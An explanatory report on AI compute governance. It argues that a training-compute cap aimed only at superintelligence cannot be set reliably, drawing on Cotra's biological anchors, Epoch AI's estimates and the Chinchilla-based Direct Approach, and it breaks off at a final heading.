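# Why the training compute needed for superintelligence cannot be pinned down

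## What a compute cap aimed only at superintelligence must know

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Regulators are interested in it because the most capable models have generally needed the most of it, and because it comes from specialised chips that governments can count. Some proposals would limit training compute solely to prevent superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. They would ban training runs above a set size and leave smaller ones unaffected.

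A cap aimed only at artificial superintelligence (ASI) needs a specific limit on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The central objection is that nobody knows what that number should be, and even supporters of strict limits make it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, and its governance team wrote in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (November 2025) that "nobody knows how many FLOP you need to train an ASI".

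### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with fractional numbers. Training compute is measured in total FLOP and is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many large AI developers bought in 2023 and 2024, does about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

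For language models there is a rule of thumb that needs only two inputs. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text that developers cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. Hence:

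training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Take DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it sends each token through only 37 billion of them, and only these active parameters enter the formula. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A single H100 running flat out at 16-bit precision would need a little over a century for this.

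The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, but not post-training, which later shapes and extends what the model can do. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training V3, and MIRI estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That differs little from the figure for V3 alone, but whoever writes a cap must specify whether it includes post-training.

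A bigger omission is that a cap on the size of single runs does not limit the research done before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The final run costs as little as it does partly because someone has already paid to find out how to do it, and a follower who learns the recipe can avoid much of that spending.

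### How large runs are, and how large they could get

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so by late 2026 the true record is probably higher, and the Grok 4 figure is best read as a lower bound. The largest data centre in Epoch's records, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. A 90-day training run using the whole site at 8-bit precision, with the chips achieving 40% of their peak speed, would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. It is not publicly known whether any developer has used a whole site of that size for one run.

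For the upper end, Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 study that the largest training run technically feasible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The researchers calculated separately how large a run each of several bottlenecks would allow.

| Bottleneck | Largest run it would allow by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, with sites spread across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
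| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays between successive steps of the calculation) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Electric power is likely to be the first constraint. The central figure has held up reasonably well. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, and at fivefold a year it would reach about 7 × 10^29. But calling a training run feasible only means that someone could do it if they paid for it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030 in its middle scenario, while investment levels off at $30 billion in its cautious one.

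The 2030 figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 400 times Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26. A cap would have little effect this decade if superintelligence takes more than the 2030 figure. If it takes less than Grok 4 did, someone has already used enough compute and lacked only the method.

The answer is hard to learn from existing models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the training compute of their leading models. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP up to mid-2025 and marks every entry from these three companies as low-precision or speculative. The more reliable estimates are mostly for models from Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Chinese developers. Epoch based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on little more than Anthropic's comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

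Epoch estimated the training compute of several other models from their test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size hardly matters when the open question spans many factors of ten. A bigger problem is that the method is circular, since an estimate that infers compute from capability cannot also be independent evidence of how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which also use a lot of computation while answering.

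### Why limit compute and not capability

MIRI's team would rather forbid dangerous abilities directly than cap compute. But people can find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain.

Testing during training only partly helps. A developer could pause a run at intervals to test the model, but the results wouldn't establish what further training would add. Similarly, testing a smaller model first doesn't establish what a larger one will be able to do. Tests can also miss abilities that better prompting or later post-training brings out.

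Compute is different because the developer fixes it in advance by choosing the model's size and the amount of data. The formula therefore gives the total before training starts, so nobody is likely to exceed the limit by accident. Outsiders can also check the total from the number of chips and how long they run. MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a run that long would be unprecedented and might draw attention. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice.

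A regulator that relies on training compute gives up precision. MIRI describes compute as only roughly tracking capability, since better data and algorithms can let a smaller run produce the stronger model. How much this matters depends on what the threshold is used for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter to pick out models that may be risky, after which regulators use evaluations to decide what, if anything, to do about them. The European Union's AI Act similarly uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. A filter can be wrong by a factor of ten and do only moderate harm, because further review follows. A cap aimed only at superintelligence has no such review, so any training run below the threshold goes ahead.

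In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. An algorithm that learns more from the same computation lowers perplexity but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called perplexity an excellent research tool, good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but argued that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows and has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A perplexity cap aimed only at superintelligence would also require knowing which perplexity corresponds to superintelligence,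 and nobody knows that either.

### What counts as superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across all cognitive domains and which they expect to come earlier. This report's slightly different definition, AI far beyond the best humans across nearly all cognitive work, is no easier to measure, because neither "substantially" nor "far" has a unit. It is also unclear how to classify a system that is well past every human in most fields but remains poor in a few.

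The vagueness of "superintelligence" matters for a compute cap because a capability must be specified before it can have a compute requirement, which is the least training compute that would produce it with the methods and data available at a given date. Scoring 90% on a particular examination, for example, has a compute requirement even if nobody has measured it. "Superintelligence" can be defined in several ways, and the compute requirements for those definitions could differ widely. Under one definition, it is a single system that beats the best specialist in each field. Under another, a great many copies of a human-level system, working together at high speed, might already qualify if they outperformed any human institution. Running those copies uses inference compute, which a cap on training does not count.

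Some recent proposals treat superintelligence as a range, which would leave no single threshold for one compute figure to mark. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up.

The capability that worries people may also arrive before superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop before there is an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce superintelligence soon afterwards. The relevant figure would then be the compute needed to train an automated researcher. Most published estimates are for human-level AI or for transformative AI, which means AI able to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Using them for superintelligence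 requires estimating how much more compute it would need, and nobody has a good measure of that.

### The objection

Suppose the definition is settled. Call the cap C. Let U be the training compute of the largest useful system that the cap is supposed to permit, and let R(t) be the compute requirement for superintelligence at date t. A superintelligence-only cap then works only if

U ≤ C < R(t)

If C is above R(t), the cap permits superintelligence. If C is below U, the cap may still prevent superintelligence, but it also forbids systems it was meant to allow, so it is no longer aimed only at superintelligence. MIRI accepts this consequence, since its proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train the largest models already in use.

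There may also be no C that works. U reflects how developers actually train, including their waste and mistakes, whereas R(t) is a minimum over every method available at the time. A clumsy run that yields an ordinary product can use more compute than an efficient run that yields something much stronger. Grok 4 is a mild example. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet observers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's. If a similar gap between good and poor methods persisted near superintelligence, U could exceed R(t), and every possible cap would be too loose or too strict.

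The statement that nobody knows R(t) combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that serious estimates of the requirement for a fixed date differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The second is that the requirement falls as algorithms and data improve, so even a correct figure goes out of date. MIRI's team sees both problems in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its training compute. Nobody has established how to convert prediction error into real abilities, so forecasters can disagree widely about the requirement at any one date. The formulas also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving quickly.

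Existing models are of limited help in narrowing the spread. Grok 4 is not superintelligent, so its 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a lower bound on the compute needed with xAI's 2025 methods. Some other combination of methods available then might have done better with the same compute, and R(t) is about the best combination. A superintelligence trained with a known amount of compute would give an upper bound, but the cap is meant to prevent anyone from building one.

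A regulator could still act if only one of these claims were true. If estimates varied widely but the requirement stayed fixed, a cautious regulator could set the cap at the lowest credible estimate, provided that estimate was above U, and raise it as research narrowed the range. If the requirement were known and fell at a known rate, the regulator could lower the cap on a schedule until it reached the compute used to train the systems it was meant to permit. With both claims true, the regulator has to guess the bottom of a wide range while the whole range falls at an uncertain rate.

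Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence takes 10^29 FLOP today, about 200 times as much as Grok 4, and that a regulator knows this and sets the cap just below it. If the requirement then falls threefold a year, a published rate that MIRI cites and suspects is too slow, it will be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP after five years, less than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. An unrevised cap would by then permit training runs more than 200 times larger than superintelligence requires.

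## Estimates based on brains and evolution

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence that can be measured as evidence for how much training compute superintelligence needs. The early forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated how fast the brain computes and tried to predict when computers would match it. But a fast enough computer still needs the right program, and finding the program may take far more computation than running it.

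In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation that search would take. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive. Her report, which builds on a colleague's estimate of the brain's speed, became the best-known attempt to derive the compute needed for training from biology.

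### How fast the brain computes

The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections across which neurons pass signals, and each carries between 0.1 and 2 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 10 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, matching the whole brain takes between 10^13 and 2 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Cotra put the central figure at about 10^15 FLOP per second when she explained this argument in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety.

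Many people distrust such a simple calculation because neurons may do complicated things internally that a count of synapses misses. Cotra answered that the brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so the processing inside neurons would make up most of the total only if each neuron took more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first, which includes counting synapses, estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. The second starts with the computation artificial systems need to approximate the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The third uses the brain's energy budget to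 limit how much it can compute, based on Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The fourth, which Carlsmith treated only briefly, is based on how much information the brain moves around.

Carlsmith gave the first method the most weight and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. His background is in philosophy, and he warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

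These estimates describe a speed that would be enough, given the right software. The minimum speed could be lower, since the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. The software is the hard part. An H100 chip runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so by Carlsmith's central estimate a single chip is fast enough to match a human brain, given the right program and enough memory to hold it.

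Machine learning developers produce a program by training it, which takes much more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Estimating training compute from the brain's speed therefore also requires an estimate of how much training a brain-like system needs.

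### A human lifetime of computation

The simplest such estimate counts the computation that one brain does while it grows up. A person takes roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. So:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed implies that a human brain performs between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP by adulthood, with a central estimate of 10^24. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that central estimate, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times that estimate. If AI systems learned as efficiently as children, developers would have had enough compute for human-level AI some time ago.

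In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) started from the same 10^24 to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI). She adjusted this figure in two steps to a median of 10^28, ten thousand times higher.

Cotra first multiplied the raw figure by about a thousand, mainly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which she equated to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, had about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Neither system was close to transformative. Evolution may also give babies a head start, such as a feel for faces or for the structure of language, that a model would have to acquire in some other way. Cotra also used a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, according to which human inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times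 as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She described her choice of a thousand as somewhat arbitrary.

The second step used an economic argument. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if so little compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She therefore gave essentially no probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, less so towards the top. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

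That argument is decent evidence about the methods companies had tried by 2020, but much weaker evidence against an untried method that needs less compute. The lifetime figure is interesting mainly because the brain seems to use such a method. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, has defended the lifetime figure as the relevant one for a system that learns as a brain does. Cotra gave the lifetime figure a probability of only 5%.

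### Six hypotheses about the training requirement

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out a design. She defined a transformative model as one that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling roughly every two and a half years instead of every 25. She considered six hypotheses, each tying the compute needed to a different biological quantity.

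| Hypothesis | What it starts from | Cotra's probability | Median, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% | 10^31 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
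| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 10^38 |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. The hypotheses' medians differ by a factor of 10^13, and the distribution around each median is also wide. Cotra told Filan that her model's overall answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

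The probabilities are judgements, and in the same interview Cotra called choosing them "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". She said that most of her critics disputed which hypothesis to believe rather than the individual estimates. Some thought the lifetime figure would be enough, and others thought that anything less than the evolution figure probably would not be.

### Where the spread comes from

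The three neural network hypotheses together hold 65% of the probability, and they use one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

**F** is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for text). Cotra set F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. She chose a higher figure because she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones, and she thought this outweighed the possibility that a transformative model might manage without some of the brain's abilities.

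**P** is the number of parameters. Cotra derived it from F by assuming that a brain-like network does about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, with a possible range of 0.1 to 1,000. Dividing 10^16 by 30 gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly below Cotra's figure for the number of synapses in the brain.

A model with P parameters is estimated to need K × P^α data points. Cotra bases K and α on earlier machine learning models, and her central values are about 1,700 and 0.8. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would then need about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

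**H** is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It determines how long one data point lasts. A language model gets feedback as soon as it predicts a word. A StarCraft model may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and a student may work on a mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, the feedback is whether an animal has reproduced, which can take years.

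If H is one subjective second, then:

10^16 × 1 × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 10^31 FLOP

If H is 10^7 subjective seconds, which is about four months:

10^16 × 10^7 × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 10^38 FLOP

The brain's speed, the size of the network and the number of data points are the same in both calculations. The first answer is about 30 times the largest training run that Epoch AI thinks feasible by 2030, and the second is hundreds of millions of times larger than that run. (Single central values do not reproduce the medians in the table exactly, because Cotra calculated those from a range for every input.)

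Cotra's case for a long horizon (a large H) starts from the ability to learn new skills. A model that transformed the economy would probably have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods don't directly produce anything close to that efficiency, so developers might have to train a model to be a good learner. Natural selection seems to have produced good learners over many generations, each lasting months or years, and telling which of two similar models learns better might also take months or years of experience.

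There are several ways around this. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do with homework. Developers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train on the steps. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. Several researchers told Cotra it was plausible that learning to predict what comes next would use most of the training compute, in which case H would be short.

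A toy model in the report illustrates how sensitive the answer is to a single assumption. It assumes that a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to about 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement more than 100,000-fold. In 2020 nobody could measure q, because the model it described did not exist.

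Uncertainty about the brain's speed matters about as much. A tenfold increase in F also means a tenfold increase in P, and because the amount of data grows with P^0.8, the training compute rises by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed spans a factor of 10,000. With H fixed at one second, the formula gives training requirements from about 2 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^34 FLOP across that range. The lowest requirement is less than the New Carlisle data centre could deliver in a 90-day run.

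To adjust from the brain to a machine, Cotra estimated how far AI lags behind the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander passed on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. He pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain little information about the algorithms of 2020. Anyone setting a cap needs to know the requirement at a particular date, which such comparisons do little to establish.

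### The genome and evolution

The genome hypothesis uses the same F and long horizon but far fewer parameters. Evolution searched over genomes, which are much more compact than the brains they produce, with the human genome holding about 750 million bytes. If researchers could search over something equally compact, they would need much less data. Cotra's median estimate under this hypothesis is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

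She doubted that anyone could quickly design such a system, and offered a smaller case as rough evidence. Mice have about as much genetic information as people do. If the genome set the data requirement, training a model smaller than a mouse's brain to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person would have cost a little over $2 million in 2020. The ordinary neural network formula gives about $200 million. Nobody had built such a model despite various attempts, which is easier to explain if the higher figure is closer to the truth.

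The evolution hypothesis assumes that human researchers can do no better than natural selection did. Cotra calculated its cost in two parts. The first animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the average ancestor over that time she took something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and she assumed a population of 10^21. Hence:

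10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's report puts the evolution figure at 10^41, which matches the product of her inputs and a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. Some later accounts misreport it, including *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), which gives 10^45.

Cotra thought it about 90% likely that this much compute or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Natural selection was a wasteful search, with populations far larger than an efficient designer would choose and a noisy signal of which animals were better. AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons, yet by this count its training used less computation than evolution did in a single second. But a ceiling of 10^41 FLOP doesn't help a regulator, because it is 5 × 10^11 times the largest training run that looks feasible by 2030.

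### How the forecast fared

Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" when she first shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She combined the training requirement with forecasts of how fast developers' compute and algorithms would improve, and got a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. That date now looks late to most forecasters.

In a 2026 review, Alexander traced the error using a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox had compared Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The main quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

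Most of the error came from underestimating software progress, the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. The two forecasters had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 3.0. Raw training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than they expected. (Their forecast for effective compute was also 3.6-fold, but this is a coincidence.) Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

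Cotra had warned that software progress was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that does not exist yet. Her argument was reasonable, but she should have raised the rate instead of lowering it. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest gains, while frontier models left more room for improvement.

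The same error affects the requirements in the table. If efficiency improved 1.3-fold a year, they would have fallen by a factor of about 4 between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 240 if it improved threefold a year. At the faster rate, the short-horizon median drops from 10^31 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is within reach this decade by Epoch AI's estimate. The lifetime median drops from 10^28 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Since Grok 4 did not transform the economy, the lifetime median looks too low for the methods developers were using in 2025. These figures assume that efficiency gains on existing models carry over to a transformative one, which Cotra doubted.

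Alexander nonetheless thinks the method worked fairly well. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, its forecast for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. A new estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate then moved it to about 2030, in line with what many forecasters now expect. Progress since 2020 has been fairly smooth and has come largely from more compute, as Cotra assumed. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that a new method would make such anchors irrelevant, but Alexander judged that no shift that large had happened by 2026. He allowed that the model's success might have been luck.

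This assessment is fair to Cotra as a forecaster, but it provides little evidence about the compute requirement. Crox could check the growth rates against five years of data, but nobody could check the anchors because nobody had trained a transformative model. The updated model's agreement with current expectations only weakly supports the anchors, because Crox's second change had lowered the model's requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP of effective compute, and because Cotra's report helped shape how forecasters think about the question.

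Some indirect evidence on the horizon length comes from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. When Alexander wrote, the best systems could handle tasks of several hours and were approaching a day. He concluded that a horizon of seconds was ruled out, since AI could already do most tasks of that length and was not yet general. But METR measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's H is the delay before feedback during training. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next token, with a horizon of about a second, and these models now complete tasks thousands of times longer. That seems to support a short horizon rather than rule it out, though later reinforcement learning, which can use longer tasks, makes the comparison less clear.

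Alexander also notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the forecast hardly moves if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. That is reassuring for predicting a date, but a regulator trying to prevent something cares about the low end of the distribution, where errors do not cancel. Cotra told Filan that giving all six hypotheses equal weight left her median much the same but considerably changed her estimate of the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years.

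### From transformative AI to superintelligence

All of Cotra's figures are for transformative AI, and she told Filan that such a model could be somewhat less capable overall than a person. Superintelligence would be much more capable. Biology has no example of a mind far beyond the best humans, so there is no measured value of F to put into the formula. If superintelligence took a model ten times as large as Cotra's, the formula would raise the compute requirement about 63-fold, and if it took a model a thousand times as large, about 250,000-fold. There is no evidence for either multiple. If many fast copies of a human-level model count as superintelligence, the model would not need to be any larger than Cotra's.

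A superintelligence would almost certainly be transformative, so training one can't take less compute than the minimum needed for transformative AI. A cap set just below that minimum would be safe, but evidence from brains can't establish what the minimum is. The human brain shows that a certain level of ability is possible, and it suggests a computing speed that is enough to support it. It doesn't show how much compute a given training method needs, and it can't rule out a method that learns more than a child does from less experience.

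Cotra based her lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on the behaviour of companies, and she expected that estimates for later years might have to be lower as algorithms improved. DeepSeek used more than 30 times that amount to train V3 in 2024. A regulator who set a cap at the lowest credible estimate in this literature would therefore ban models already in ordinary use.

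## Estimates based on scaling laws and forecasting models

Existing language models give more direct evidence than brains do, because researchers can train many of them at different sizes and measure how fast they improve. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022 with more than 400 models and used the results to design one called Chinchilla. The formula they fitted, the Chinchilla law, relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

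Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI used this law in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) to estimate the training compute for transformative AI. Their method, the Direct Approach, calculates how much training a model would need before experts could no longer tell its writing from a person's. They offered it as an alternative to Cotra's biological estimates, which have many free variables and make no testable predictions about intermediate systems.

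### What the Chinchilla law measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave a probability of p to the token that did come next, its error on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. A probability of one half makes the error 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth makes it 2.3 nats. The model's loss, L, is its average error over a large amount of text. According to the law:

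L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The rest are constants, for which Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (The online version of the Direct Approach from Epoch AI has 306 for A, which would change the compute figures below by about a factor of two.)

E is the irreducible error, which remains because even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several sensible words a writer will choose. The second term is the extra error from the model being too small, and the third is the extra error from too little data. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which puts its error about 0.25 nats above E. Its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

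This excess error falls slowly as training compute, C, increases. If developers always choose the best balance of parameters and tokens, the excess is proportional to C^−0.154, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3 million times as much compute.

As MIRI's team noted, the formula does not relate a given error to a given ability. The Direct Approach is an attempt to relate the two.

### From prediction error to indistinguishable text

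Barnett and Besiroglu's main premise is that a model is competent at a task if its work can't be told apart from a competent human's. For example, if experts can't tell a model's research papers from a good scientist's, even after checking whether the results hold up, the model can do whatever writing such papers requires. A model can also be competent without imitating humans well, as with a Go program that can beat every human but still plays in a way that an expert recognises at once. The compute needed for a convincing imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for the same level of skill, provided the scaling law holds.

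Next they calculated how much text a judge would have to read. Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely a human writer and the model each are to produce any given token. The judge starts with even odds and updates them after every token. The model's excess error is also the average amount of evidence in each token of human text, measured as a change in the logarithm of the odds. With an excess of 0.01 nats, each token shifts the odds by about 1%, so reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes:

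ln 10 / 0.01 ≈ 230 tokens

At Chinchilla's 0.25 nats, nine tokens would be enough.

Real judges miss most of the evidence. To allow for this, Barnett and Besiroglu divided each update by a constant, the slowdown factor. With a slowdown factor of 50, a judge would need to read 11,500 tokens instead of 230. That is about two scientific papers, which Epoch AI estimates average 5,600 tokens each.

The scaling law then converts the excess error into compute. An excess of 0.01 nats corresponds to about 6 × 10^32 FLOP, a billion times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

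Nobody has measured the two remaining inputs, which are the slowdown factor and the length of text over which a model has to pass as human before it would transform the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu estimated both by polling their colleagues. They put the slowdown between about 10 and 290, and the length between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens, with a 15% chance of a value beyond either end of each range. Epoch AI's online version uses a similar slowdown, with a median of 53, and a slightly wider range of lengths. It bases the lengths on scientific papers because automating science seemed a likely way for AI to become transformative.

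The answer depends heavily on both guesses, because the compute requirement grows with roughly the 6.5th power of the length divided by the slowdown. Applying the formula to Epoch's values gives these requirements, in FLOP:

| Length of text | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 53 | Slowdown of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 2 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^22 |
| 5,600 tokens (one paper) | 2 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^25 |
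| 222,000 tokens (a long book) | 5 × 10^45 | 9 × 10^40 | 10^36 |

For a single paper, replacing an alert judge with a slow one lowers the compute required by a factor of about 3 billion. The estimates in the table range from below the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla to far above Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution.

With the scaling law fixed at its central values, Barnett and Besiroglu's two ranges imply a median of about 2 × 10^34 FLOP and a 70% chance that the figure is between roughly 10^27 and 10^41. Some of the probability fell on amounts that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treated each of these large runs as evidence against somewhat larger ones too. Deleting only the amounts already used would have created an implausible cutoff, with 10^25 FLOP impossible and slightly more than that as likely as before.

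Epoch AI later made a further correction because the method gives an upper bound rather than a best guess. It moved each estimate two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a log scale, so 10^39 became 10^35. This 10,000-fold reduction was based on judgement. The resulting forecast had a median of 2029 for transformative AI and an 80% range from 2025 to 2084.

### Barnett's own estimates

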